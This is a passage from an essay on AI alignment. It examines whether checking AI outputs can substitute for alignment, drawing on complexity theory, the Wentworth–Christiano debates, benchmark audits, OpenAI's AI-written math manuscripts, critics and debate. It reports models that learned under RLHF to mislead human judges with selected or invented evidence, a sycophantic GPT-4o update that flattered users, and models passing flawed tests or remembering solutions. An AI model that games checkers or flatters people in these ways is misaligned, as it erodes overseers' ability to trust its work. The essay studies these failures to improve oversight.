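Developers could avoid many of these surprises if they could predict the side effects of training beforehand. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) measured how well this currently works. They fine-tuned four models on one value at a time from Anthropic's constitution and recorded how each change affected the models' support for 66 values when two values conflicted. They then tried to predict which effects would be largest.

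Predictions based on comparing written descriptions of the values were almost useless, with a correlation of 0.05 between the predicted and actual rankings (1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation). Using examples of each value in action gave better predictions. The best, with a correlation of 0.45, came from comparing the model's internal activity when it applied one value with its activity when it applied another. No method of this kind could have exceeded about 0.89, because it gives each pair of values a single similarity score, even though teaching honesty may affect kindness more than the reverse.

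A correlation of 0.45 accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in the rankings (0.45² ≈ 0.2), but it is a real improvement over guessing from the descriptions. The most successful methods used information from inside the learner, which fits the theory that a learner's own tendencies determine what it learns from its examples.

In 2012, Muehlhauser and Helm objected that a machine trained on good examples would learn the wrong principle from them. That objection is weaker now, because current models often learn roughly the right principle, sometimes from surprisingly few examples. But developers still can't tell from the examples which principle a model has learned. They have to test the model, and the tests reveal only the failures that somebody thought to look for.

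Reliable predictions of how often models will misbehave would answer the objection. To test such predictions, one team could publish a range for each of 100 new models before training them, with 95% confidence in each range. A second team would then choose the test situations, which would need to include weeks of unsupervised work because nearly all the evidence so far comes from conversations, games and short simulations. If about 95 of the results fell within their ranges, the ranges were narrow enough to be useful, and none of the misses was severe, developers would no longer depend on having thought of the right test.

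## Checking the answers: when it is easier than producing them

A developer who can't predict how a model will behave could still have someone inspect each answer before anybody acts on it. It would then matter much less which rule the model had learned from its examples, because people would throw away the bad answers. This proposal also requires less of the people in charge than the other three do, because they only have to recognize good behaviour, not define it or instil it in a machine.

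### The case for checking

Many things are far easier to check than to produce. A sudoku can take an hour to solve, but checking a finished grid only requires confirming that each row, column and box contains nine different digits. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, by the AI researcher Jason Wei, gives this example and that of a website like Instagram, which takes engineers years to write, although anyone can quickly see whether it works. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (Cook, 2024) gives a more extreme example. If somebody multiplies two 1,000-digit prime numbers, nobody else can realistically recover them from the product, but a computer can check a proposed pair in a split second. When checking is that easy, even a very unreliable AI can be useful.

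Mathematicians have taken checking furthest. In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof of Kepler's conjecture about the densest way to stack equal spheres. After years of work, the referees reported that they were 99% certain it was correct. Hales and a large team then rewrote the proof so that computers could check every step, and finished in 2014. One of the programs they used, HOL Light, depends on a core of a few hundred lines of code. People can examine that core thoroughly and then trust it to check proofs much too long for anyone to read.

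Yudkowsky argued that people couldn't verify an AI's contributions to the hardest safety problems. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who helped develop the training of language models on human feedback, replied in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) that this didn't match experience in research and development, where verification is "much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain". He has also pointed out that reviewing a paper takes less work than writing one, and that investigators often catch a fraud with a tiny fraction of the effort that went into it.

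Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI and later at Anthropic, makes a similar claim but expects the checkers to need help. In his talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, he imagines a model that writes an entire code base. People would miss many of the subtle bugs, as they do in code written by humans. But if a second model points out a possible bug, a person can check whether it is real much more easily than she could have found it herself.

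### What complexity theory adds

Complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require, has an exact version of this difference. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a proof that a computer can check in such a time. For example, deciding whether a sudoku grid of any size can be completed is in NP, because a completed grid is the proof. Every problem in P is also in NP. Most computer scientists believe that some problems in NP are not in P, though nobody has proved this. If they are right, then some problems have solutions that can be checked quickly, but no method can always find those solutions quickly.

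In 2022 John Wentworth, an independent AI safety researcher, objected that this comparison is circular. NP contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check, so it isn't evidence of how common such problems are. His counterexample was writing a program that eventually stops, which anyone can do in one line. But Turing proved that no method can determine, for every program, whether it will stop, so here producing an answer is easier than checking one.

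Christiano replied that if a program didn't obviously stop, he would send it back and ask for a clearer one. This is a good reply, because a person can delegate work without being able to judge every possible answer. She needs to get one answer she can recognize as good and to reject any she isn't sure about. She would still be fooled by a program that seems obviously to stop but doesn't.

It is also easier to prove that a fault exists than that none does, since a single successful attack proves that a program has a security hole but no single test proves that it has none. Wentworth observed that writing secure software is easier than verifying that somebody else's is secure. Christiano agreed, but thought that a correct report of a hole would nearly always be easy to confirm, if necessary by breaking into the program. Both points seem right to me as far as they go, and Leike's second model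 depends on Christiano's. When it reports a bug, the person checking only has to decide whether that bug is real. If it reports nothing, she still has to work out whether there is a bug anywhere.

The analogy to P and NP has a more basic limit. Those classes apply only once somebody has written down exactly what counts as a solution, and nobody has done that for a question like "is this plan safe?" This point came up in the discussion of Wentworth's later essay *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024). Wentworth wrote that he couldn't state a formal test for which refrigerator would be best by his own long-term values. A reader answered that choosing a refrigerator therefore isn't a problem in the complexity-theory sense, so it can't be a hard one in that sense either.

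### The client and the expert

*Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (Wentworth, 2023), part of the series "Why Not Just...", starts with a comedy sketch. A client asks an expert to draw seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another, some with green ink and some with transparent ink. On a flat sheet of paper, at most two lines can be perpendicular to each other. The expert tries to explain this, but the client concludes that the job is possible in principle.

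Wentworth thinks this usually happens when people delegate intellectual work they couldn't have done themselves. The expert may hand over something that looks right and conceal its problems. He may also be honest but guess wrongly what the client wanted, or each may mistakenly believe the other has understood. A client who knows nothing about the subject can't reliably choose a good expert either, and can't improve by trial and error, because she doesn't notice the errors.

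His example with a language model involves no deception. Somebody asks an early GPT model whether people will be happy with the results of a plan it has just proposed, and the model produces the sort of text that usually follows such a question. A colleague inspects the model's internals and finds that it is only predicting text and isn't trying to deceive anyone, so their boss decides to trust the answer. Nobody has noticed that the answer was never an estimate of whether people would be happy.

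The first commenter, Jonathan Paulson, objected that the argument "proves way too much". Tim Cook couldn't design an iPhone and the head of Boeing couldn't design an airliner, yet both products work. Wentworth replied that delegation mostly succeeds when the buyer could have done each piece of the work, when the product is standardized, or when the buyer only has to keep up appearances. He guessed that Boeing's planes were "wildly suboptimal all over the place". He may be right, but a plane can waste fuel and still land safely. Buyers evidently miss many faults, and for AI safety we would need to know how often they miss the dangerous ones.

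Another commenter, DirectedEvolution, argued that a buyer doesn't need to understand the work if he can recognize the result. President Kennedy could have offered a prize for landing Americans on the Moon without knowing how to build a rocket, since anyone could see whether they had landed and come home. Louis XV, who died of smallpox, couldn't have bought a vaccine the same way, because his era had no standard method of testing whether a medicine worked. This explains a good deal about when delegation works. But people could see that Apollo 11 had succeeded only after it flew, and the proposal for AI is to check the answers before anybody acts on them. If an answer is a plan for controlling a dangerous machine, it may be too late to correct the plan once the result is visible.

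Simon Fischer gave software as a counterexample, because clients who can't program can still click around and see whether a feature works. Wentworth mentioned his uncle, who runs a septic business and paid for a customer-tracking app that turned out to be a mess. Fischer pointed out that the uncle had noticed the app was bad. Wentworth agreed, but said his uncle couldn't recognize a competent developer beforehand and couldn't afford to keep paying for whole apps until he found one. A buyer who can reject bad work can avoid using it but may never get good work, and a company racing its competitors may be reluctant to keep rejecting what it gets.

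Steven Byrnes raised what I think is the hardest objection for Wentworth, which is that people who can't recognize a good solution from an AI won't recognize one from human researchers either, so the argument gives no reason to prefer human research. In a later review, Vanessa Kosoy added that if checking a solution were no easier than producing one, somebody who had solved the problem could never convince anyone else, and she doesn't think the world is like that. Wentworth replied to Byrnes that people who want to hand the problem over usually haven't tried to understand it, whereas people who work on it get better at judging solutions. Holden Karnofsky, who favours using AI in safety research, said this was partly why he wanted people to do such research now.

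So they disagree less about what to do than one might expect. Wentworth thinks anyone who hopes to delegate should learn enough to judge the results, and that even partial understanding helps. If he is right, checking can be part of a plan, but the harder work is still necessary.

### Two hoses

Wentworth and Christiano had already tried to settle part of their disagreement with an air conditioner. A portable air conditioner with a single hose blows hot air out of the window, and warm air from outside leaks in to replace it. A second hose avoids this by supplying the machine with outside air. Wentworth thought buyers would gladly pay for the second hose if they understood the problem, so he considered single-hose machines a good example of a fault that the market doesn't correct because buyers don't see it. Christiano thought Wentworth was exaggerating the fault.

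Wentworth taped a cardboard second hose to his own air conditioner and announced in advance that he would measure the effect by the difference between the indoor and outdoor temperatures. He expected the second hose to increase this difference by about 100%, and Christiano expected 33–43%. *Air Conditioner Test Results & Discussion* (2022) reports that it increased by 10% with the fan on low and 19% with the fan on high, so both predictions were too high.

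But the room was 13.1°F cooler than the outdoors even with the machine switched off, probably because the neighbouring rooms were cool. The air conditioner therefore hadn't caused most of the difference Wentworth measured. Compared with the machine-off temperature, the room was 2.6°F cooler with one hose and 5.1°F cooler with two, which agreed with his original guess. He warned readers to be suspicious of this comparison, since he had chosen it after seeing the data.

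He still concluded that buyers would be foolish to forgo a $20 hose on a machine that costs $300–500. A commenter who had designed consumer products disagreed, arguing that the single-hose machine had done its job by cooling the room to about 66°F on a hot day, and that people who wanted two hoses could already buy a two-hose machine. This seems a fair reply about air conditioners, and it suggests that checking whether the room felt cool enough was adequate for buyers' purposes.

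The experiment is better evidence for Wentworth's view than the market is. Two careful people agreed on how to measure something as simple as temperature, and one of them put nine thermometers in the room, but their measure still mostly captured something else. They found out because Wentworth also tested the room with the machine off.

### Honest mistakes are enough

The evaluation gap is the difference between an answer being good and looking good to whoever checks it. A dishonest AI could exploit this gap, but an honest AI's answers can also look better than they are. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), therefore discusses failures of evaluation separately from "scheming", in which an AI deliberately undermines the people overseeing it. Without scheming, a model may still tell checkers what they already believe, or find a way around the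 tests meant to judge its code. The checkers may also not know how to judge an answer.

The distinction affects how good a check has to be. Carlsmith imagines an employer whose review can catch a programmer's innocent bugs but not bugs the programmer has tried to hide. That review is adequate if the programmer is honest. But an honest AI may still need a lot of checking, because innocent mistakes can also be hard to see.

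We can work out how many get through. Let *r* be the share of a model's answers that are right, *a* the share of right answers that the checker accepts, and *w* the share of wrong answers that she accepts. The share of accepted answers that are wrong is

(1 − *r*)*w* / [*ra* + (1 − *r*)*w*].

Suppose that 70% of a model's answers are right, and that the checker accepts 95% of the right ones and 30% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 answers, she accepts 665 right ones and 90 wrong ones, so about 12% of what she accepts is wrong. On harder questions, suppose that only 20% of the answers are right, and that she still accepts 95% of the right ones but now accepts 60% of the wrong ones. She then accepts 190 right answers and 480 wrong ones, so about 72% of what she accepts is wrong.

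| Answers that are right | Wrong answers she accepts | Accepted answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 30% | 12% |
| 70% | 60% | 21% |
| 20% | 30% | 56% |
| 20% | 60% | 72% |

The rows in between show that accepted answers are wrong more often mainly because the model is wrong more often. Even if the checker were as accurate on the hard questions as on the easy ones, more than half of the answers she accepted would be wrong. In the last row her checking achieves very little, since 80% of the answers were wrong before she looked at them. These numbers are invented, and the next section reports what researchers have measured. But the two things that make checking fail tend to occur together, because questions that are hard for the model are often hard for the checker too.

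Carlsmith compares kinds of research by how easily people can evaluate them. Some work can be judged by whether a number improves, such as a program's running time. In most experimental science the judgement is less clear-cut, but new data regularly expose mistakes, and he thinks people's record of evaluating such work is fairly good. In philosophy or long-range forecasting, people can only think about an argument and discuss it, and they go on disagreeing. Much safety research is experimental, and he is fairly optimistic about checking that part. Some of it, such as an argument that a new kind of system won't cause a catastrophe, is closer to philosophy.

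### Training on the answers that pass

Developers use checks to filter answers, and they also train models on the answers that pass. This training can change which errors the models make.

Take the model that is right 70% of the time, and divide its errors into two kinds. Obvious errors make up 23% of its answers, and the checker accepts 9% of them. Persuasive errors make up 7%, and she accepts 99% of them. Together that is the same 30% of wrong answers as before (0.23 × 0.09 + 0.07 × 0.99 = 0.09, and 0.09/0.30 = 30%). She still accepts 95% of right answers. After each round of checking, the developers train the model to produce the three kinds of answer in the proportions in which she accepted them. After *n* rounds, the proportions are

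0.70 × 0.95ⁿ : 0.23 × 0.09ⁿ : 0.07 × 0.99ⁿ.

| Rounds | Right | Obvious errors | Persuasive errors | Answers she accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 23% | 7% | 76% |
| 2 | 90% | under 1% | 10% | 95% |
| 10 | 87% | 0% | 13% | 96% |
| 50 | 56% | 0% | 44% | 97% |
| 100 | 14% | 0% | 86% | 98% |

The training works very well for the first two rounds. Then the model slowly gets worse while the checker accepts a growing share of its answers, so someone who watched only that share would think the model was still improving.

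The decline depends on assuming that persuasive errors pass slightly more often than right answers. If the checker accepted only 90% of persuasive errors, right answers would gradually replace them. But she can easily find an error more acceptable than the truth. It may agree with something she mistakenly believes, or sound confident where the right answer has to admit that the evidence is unclear. Whether or not persuasive errors pass more often, nearly all the errors that remain after a couple of rounds are of the kind she can't see.

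This calculation doesn't require the model to want approval, and the model could be a pure imitator. The developers and their checker create the selection pressure by repeatedly choosing whatever scores best. A model that did seek approval might find persuasive errors faster, but the imitator also produces them.

A hundred rounds with the same checker is a pessimistic assumption, because developers revise their checks. They can also include questions they already know the answers to, which would reveal the falling accuracy. Those questions help as long as the errors on them resemble the errors on questions nobody can answer.

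### Remedies and what they assume

Leike's remedy is to have models criticize answers before a person judges them. In the hardest case above, suppose that critics expose half of the wrong answers that would otherwise have passed, without casting doubt on any right ones. Then *w* falls from 60% to 30%, and the share of accepted answers that are wrong falls from 72% to 56%. To do better, critics have to find most of the serious faults, and people have to recognize those faults when shown them. Christiano was encouraged about people's ability to do this by entries from a contest for code with hidden malicious behaviour, because even laypeople could understand the tricks fairly quickly when somebody pointed them out. Finding the faults is harder if the critic learned from the same text as the model it criticizes, because it may share the same misconceptions.

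In debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, two models argue for opposite answers and a person decides who has won. Suppose a model claims to know the sum of about a million numbers, and the judge has time for only a few small additions. The opponent asks for the totals of the two halves. If the overall sum is wrong, either the two totals don't add up to it, which the judge can see, or at least one of them is wrong. The opponent picks a wrong one and asks for the totals of its halves. Since 2²⁰ is just over a million, twenty steps lead to a single number, which the judge can look up.

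Irving and his colleagues proved that perfect debaters could, by debating, settle a class of problems thought to be much wider than NP for a judge with limited time. The method assumes that a false claim always breaks down into something false that the judge can check, and that the opponent can find it. The first assumption holds for addition, but an argument about whether a plan is safe may come down to a judgement that the judge is no better at making than before the debate. Wentworth doubts that people can generally follow such exchanges, and cites the unreliability of juries, which also hear lawyers attack each other's cases.

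Decomposition divides the checking into small tasks. In Christiano's most ambitious version, a person does a little of the work and passes subquestions to AI assistants, which do a little and pass on smaller subquestions, until each is simple enough to answer directly. In an essay on his differences with Christiano, Wentworth says his main response is to "run away screaming", because he thinks delegation goes wrong at every level. The method works only if people can judge the parts of a problem separately and very reliably. If a conclusion depends on 1,000 judgements, each with an independent 0.1% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one mistake is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. Carlsmith doubts that a huge team of ordinary online workers could evaluate new research in string theory, however finely somebody divided the task and however many AI debates they listened to. He adds that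 checking work at the level of the best human experts should be considerably easier than checking work far beyond it.

When people can't judge a piece of work directly, they often judge whoever produced it. Carlsmith suggests doing the same with AI. If researchers can grade answers to physics problems at difficulty levels 1 and 2 but not at level 3, they can train a model on level 1 and see whether it remains reliable at level 2. The result is evidence about its reliability at level 3, provided that the step from 2 to 3 resembles the step from 1 to 2 and that the model isn't deliberately misleading them. Tools for reading a model's internal activity might provide further evidence.

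A formal proof avoids most of these difficulties, because a small program can check it however clever or dishonest its author was. But somebody has to state what the proof should establish. Wentworth thinks that specifying in a formal language what he wants a program to do would take at least as much work as writing the program. The proof's guarantee also holds only if its assumptions about the world are correct, as with Weld and Etzioni's constraints. The speaker in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, considers verification an important part of AI safety. But the speaker expects that machine learning will remain better than explicitly written software at some tasks, and that people will have to manage the risks of those tasks in other ways.

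## How often checkers catch errors that nobody tried to hide

Programmers review one another's work every day and keep records of it, so software offers more evidence about checking than most fields. Many projects check a proposed change, called a pull request, in two ways. Automated tests run the program and compare its behaviour with what somebody expected. Then a person reads the change and decides whether to merge it into the shared code.

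### Code that passes its tests

In *Research Update* (2025), the non-profit METR compared these two checks on 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. An agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the human developers' tests in 38% of its attempts. METR's staff then read 15 of its solutions, four of which had passed, and would not have merged any of them as they stood. Only one of those four failed to do its main job, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own, and most had poor documentation or formatting. METR estimated that fixing these four would take an average of 26 minutes each. The original developers had needed an average of 1.3 hours per task.

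METR's staff didn't run these projects, and they knew that an AI had written the code. A larger METR study, *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), avoided both weaknesses. Four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project, reviewed 296 solutions by five models without knowing whether a person or a machine had written them. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of 500 real programming problems with automated tests, and 265 of the solutions had passed those tests.

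The maintainers also reviewed 47 human solutions that their projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by that figure, so a model with 34% of its solutions accepted would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI solutions that passed the tests. Some of the rejected solutions were just untidy, but others broke unrelated code or didn't fix the reported problem.

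Each model had only one attempt and couldn't respond to feedback, whereas a human developer usually can. The newest model dates from September 2025, so current ones may do better. If everything the projects had merged was good enough, the 68% also implies that careful expert reviewers reject about a third of good work.

### When the test is wrong

Automated tests can reject good work too. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them (about 82). One problem's tests required a function named "get_annotation", which the problem's description never mentioned, so a correct solution that used any other name would fail. Another problem's tests covered three bugs, though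 its description mentioned only one.

Three experts had independently vetted each of these problems in 2024, when OpenAI built the set to remove such faults. The 82 problems make up about 16% of the set's 500 problems, but the audit didn't cover 362 of the 500.

METR's maintainers found far fewer wrongful rejections. They looked at failed solutions to 27 problems and found that tests had rejected a valid solution to only one. The two results are compatible because OpenAI chose problems that a strong model kept failing, where faulty tests are most likely to turn up, and because a faulty test can also reject a solution that was bad anyway.

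OpenAI also found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that the auditors considered almost impossible to solve from the problem descriptions. In at least one case, the model remembered a detail missing from the description because it had seen notes about a later version of the software. All the leading models OpenAI tested could recite parts of some problems or their solutions, so a pass may partly reflect memory.

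In February 2026 OpenAI recommended a newer set, SWE-bench Pro. It later audited that set too, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, and withdrew the recommendation. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents investigated these in depth and a researcher made the final decisions, which marked 200 tasks as broken (27.4% of all 731). Human engineers, with five reviewing each task, marked 249 as broken (34.1%).

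The best model passed 80.3% of the tasks. If the engineers are right that only 65.9% of the tasks are sound, the model passed broken tasks amounting to at least 14.4% of the total (80.3 − 65.9). Some of these probably had tests that checked too little. In others, the model may have guessed or remembered a requirement missing from its instructions.

The two groups of auditors also disagreed most about tests that check too little. The engineers named this as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, and the agents in 4.1%. Such faults are also easy to miss because hardly anyone investigates a pass, whereas when a strong model keeps failing a problem, somebody eventually asks whether the problem is broken. Audits that start from failures will therefore tend to find tests that are too strict and overlook those that are too lenient.

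Errors also went unnoticed in FrontierMath, a collection of extremely hard math problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted for the research organization Epoch AI. Grading is simple, because a program compares each answer with a key. But Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that an update in June 2026 corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed another 12, which together make up 42% of the collection. When Epoch first released the collection, it estimated that 7% of the problems were erroneous, and it repeated that figure in *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models*. The later count may include smaller faults than the estimate did, but a sixfold difference suggests that the original vetting missed many errors.

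### More code than people can read

The maintainers in METR's study were paid to review carefully. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens to review in an ordinary company when AI writes most of the code. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software firm asked its engineers to double their output of merged changes within a year. The paper analyses 196,212 changes by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026.

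The firm didn't reach its target until the tenth month. By then, about 90% of changes were labeled as AI-written. There were 3.1 times as many changes as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer had about twice as many changes to review.

| Share of all changes | At first | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one person reviewed it | 89% | 68% |
| An AI reviewed it | about 19% | about 84% |
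| A person reviewed it and wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| A person approved it without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |

The study by He and colleagues found no sign that more bad code was getting through, although one would expect it to. The share of changes that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. This is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. But these measures miss outages, undiscovered bugs and code that will be hard to change in three years, so they can't show whether the firm's AI reviewers catch what people used to catch or its errors haven't surfaced yet. The firm may also have used AI mostly for safer changes.

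Reviewers elsewhere seem to be reading less closely too. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined between 54,000 and 162,000 merged changes per quarter. Human reviewers wrote roughly half as many comments per thousand lines of code as they had in early 2024. Comments fell on both AI-written and other changes. The code may simply have improved, but the paper presents the drop as a hint of reduced attention.

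*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) surveyed developers to test whether those who used AI for review had less difficulty with the volume of code. The results did not support the idea that AI review removes the difficulty. However, interviews suggested that overloaded teams may be the ones that turn to AI reviewers, so the survey doesn't rule out that the tools help.

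### Seven hundred manuscripts

Checking is most reliable when a computer can verify a formal proof, and mathematicians now have a large, recent test of how widely that method can be applied. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts, written largely by an unreleased model and covering 372 groups of related results. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the company had given the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant enough. An outside advisory group of mathematicians that OpenAI consulted has not endorsed the findings.

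About 42% of the main results come with proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). OpenAI has warned that some of the results without Lean proofs may contain errors.

People found some errors within a day. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on 7 October because of a sign error, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*, citing Retraction Watch. The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and affected the other two. OpenAI also revised 14 more, correcting proofs, statements, assumptions and citations. According to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, OpenAI says its internal audit found the errors, but Infobae credits outside experts.

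Those 17 manuscripts are 2.4% of the total, but that isn't an estimate of the error rate, because nobody could have read 722 research papers in a day. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told reporters that he expected most of the results to be right or repairable, but some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He was mainly worried about the majority that had no Lean proof.

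Some manuscripts are hard to check because they are hard to read. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician reports that a colleague tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. She also asked OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol about one of the best-known results, and it called the result "a serious hallucination". Without an expert or a formal proof to check it, that verdict might be wrong too.

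Developers can also misjudge their own models' proofs. In February 2026 OpenAI tried an internal model on ten research problems from the First Proof challenge. *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) says that correctness was "hard to establish without expert review". OpenAI at first thought the model's answer to the second problem was probably right, but changed its mind after outside mathematicians examined it.

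A formal proof needn't take long where one is possible. Mint reports that OpenAI's model spent about 88 hours on its proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid motion, and another 17 hours formalizing and verifying it.

But a Lean proof can still prove the wrong statement, and no proof checker checks whether an idea is new or properly credited. In August 2026 OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, in which every argument had a Lean proof. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them.

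Epoch AI collected 68 unsolved problems for models to attempt in Lean. Volunteers and mathematicians had already translated 50 of them into formal language, and Epoch had AI translate the other 18. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* warns that these translations may contain errors, because Epoch's staff are not Lean experts. The program that checks the proofs can withstand deliberate attempts to cheat, but it would still accept an honest proof of a mistranslated problem.

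### Two papers and the people who knew the answers

Most research has nothing like Lean. Reviewers have to judge whether an experiment was well chosen and whether the conclusion follows from it, and they often disagree. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, had two committees review some of the same papers in 2014 and again in 2021. The committees disagreed on roughly a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the process had been repeated. These figures are consistent because if each committee accepts 25 of 100 papers and they agree on only about half of those, each accepts some 12 that the other rejects, which makes about 25 disagreements.

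Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, used better-informed reviewers. They gave the central questions of two unpublished papers to an agent built on Claude Opus 4.8, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each. The researchers who had written the original papers then graded the agent's results, giving one a 2 out of 6 and the other a 1, both clear rejections. In one of its papers, the agent had tried a few signals without success and concluded that no such signal could work, which the reviewer called a "huge leap".

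The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Two papers are also too few to give a rate. But the faults they named were plain enough that Kirgis and colleagues could find many of them in the agent's own files. A copy of the model had acted as a reviewer throughout and never recommended acceptance. It had criticized, for example, the small sets of hand-picked examples that the human experts later found so damaging.

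The agent responded to this criticism mostly by adding caveats. It had trouble telling the serious faults from the trivial ones because the AI reviewer listed them together. A different AI reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts, and the agent mentioned that recommendation in its final reports. The researchers also point out that both papers were bad, so the stricter reviewer may reject everything. Someone would have to test it on good papers to find out.

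### Training on people's approval

Repeated selection for approval can in principle make errors harder to see. Jiaxin Wen and colleagues (2024) tested this with human judges in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained small language models to answer questions about long texts and solve programming problems, using rewards that stood in for human approval. Then they paid people to decide whether answers were correct, giving them three to ten minutes for each.

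After the training, people accepted more of the answers, but no more of the answers were correct. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by about 24 percentage points on the reading questions and 18 on the programming problems. Nobody had asked the models to deceive anyone. On the reading questions they had learned to support wrong answers with selected or invented evidence, and their programs had become harder to read. The models were tiny by today's standards and the judges were in a hurry, so these numbers can't be applied to a careful expert checking a current model. They do show that real people can get worse at catching errors after a model is trained this way.

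In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that it had trained partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The new version did well in the company's automated tests, and users in a trial liked it. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. The updated model flattered people and endorsed bad ideas, and the company began to withdraw it within days. Users' approval had been a poor check on the model's advice, and the complaints that led to the correction came only after the release.

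In experiments with about 1,600 people, Myra Cheng and colleagues (2025) found that participants who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering model rated its answers higher and trusted it more than those who talked to a less agreeable one. The experiments tested advice rather than factual answers, so they don't measure how many errors people miss, but they suggest that the people who benefit most from criticism will often rate it lower.

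### What critics and debate add

William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI (2022) had a model criticize summaries, and people who saw its criticisms found about 50% more flaws than people who worked alone. Nat McAleese and colleagues (2024), also at OpenAI, trained a critic for computer code. When the code contained errors a model had made on its own, judges preferred the critic's reviews to those of paid human reviewers in 63% of cases. The critic also invented faults, but people working with it caught about as many bugs as it did alone, with fewer false alarms.

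These critics were much weaker than the agents that OpenAI used on SWE-bench Pro in 2026. Those agents could run the tests and search the code, and they agreed with the engineers' labels in 74% of the categories they flagged. But the audit doesn't measure how much the agents improved human judgement, because no group of engineers worked through the same tasks without the automated filter.

Debate has produced larger gains, mainly where the judge lacks information. Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) asked people questions about stories they weren't allowed to read, while the debating models could quote from the text. The judges were right 88% of the time after a debate and 60% without one. Training the debaters to be more persuasive made the judges more accurate, whereas Wen and colleagues found the opposite for a model that argues unopposed.

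Debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can see everything the debaters can. Zachary Kenton and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind used weaker models to judge stronger ones. Debate beat answering directly when only the debaters had read the text, but results were mixed for subjects such as mathematics, where the judge had the same information. Salman Rahman and colleagues (2025) tested debate on disputed claims about COVID-19. People judged the claims about 10% more accurately after hearing two AI advisers than after hearing one. The gain was about 15% for people with mainstream views and 5% for sceptics.

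All these debate experiments used questions with known answers so that the judges could be scored. They show that debate can give a judge facts that the judge could have looked up. They provide much less evidence about how debate would work on a question like whether a research direction is promising, where experts who have read everything still disagree.

### How to tell whether the gap is closing

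The better the formal test, the more the remaining errors lie outside the work itself. When a proof passes a sound checker, people still have to decide whether they stated the right theorem. Tests for code leave more to judge, because a program can behave correctly in every tested case and still be hard for the next person to change. Research may have no test at all, and the result of advice may appear only after somebody has followed it. Better models might reduce the number of uncaught errors even there, by making fewer errors or finding more of them, but a rising pass rate can't show that, because it would also rise if the models only became more convincing.

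An experiment would need a second, much more thorough check on answers that have already passed the ordinary one. Researchers could take a series of models, each better at passing the ordinary check than the last, and have the same kinds of reviewers accept or reject their work under the same time limits. They would then randomly select 500 accepted answers from each model and determine which were correct, using formal proofs, specialists given several weeks, or a year of actual use. Developers would have to keep the results out of training.

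Suppose reviewers accept 60% of the oldest model's answers and 90% of the newest model's, and 20% of the oldest model's accepted answers are wrong. If the error rate among the newest model's accepted answers is 5%, with a margin of error of about two percentage points, the gap between accepted and correct answers is closing. If that rate is still 20%, unnoticed errors have risen from 12% of all answers (0.6 × 0.2) to 18% (0.9 × 0.2), even though every reviewer would report that the models had improved. Training a second copy of each model without using reviewer approval as a training signal would show whether that signal was responsible for the change.

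OpenAI's manuscripts would be a good place to start. Specialists could judge 100 results picked at random from those without a Lean proof, since the ones that already have Lean proofs may have been the easiest to formalize. A separate team could then try to formalize all 100. A failed attempt wouldn't prove a result false, but a gap that nobody could repair in a proof the specialists had accepted would count as a miss.

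## Rebuttals that do depend on a maximizer

The objections to rules, upbringing, examples and checking still apply when the machine is a clerk or an imitator. Some other replies that beginners often hear apply only to a maximizer. They are among the best known in the field and usually the most alarming.

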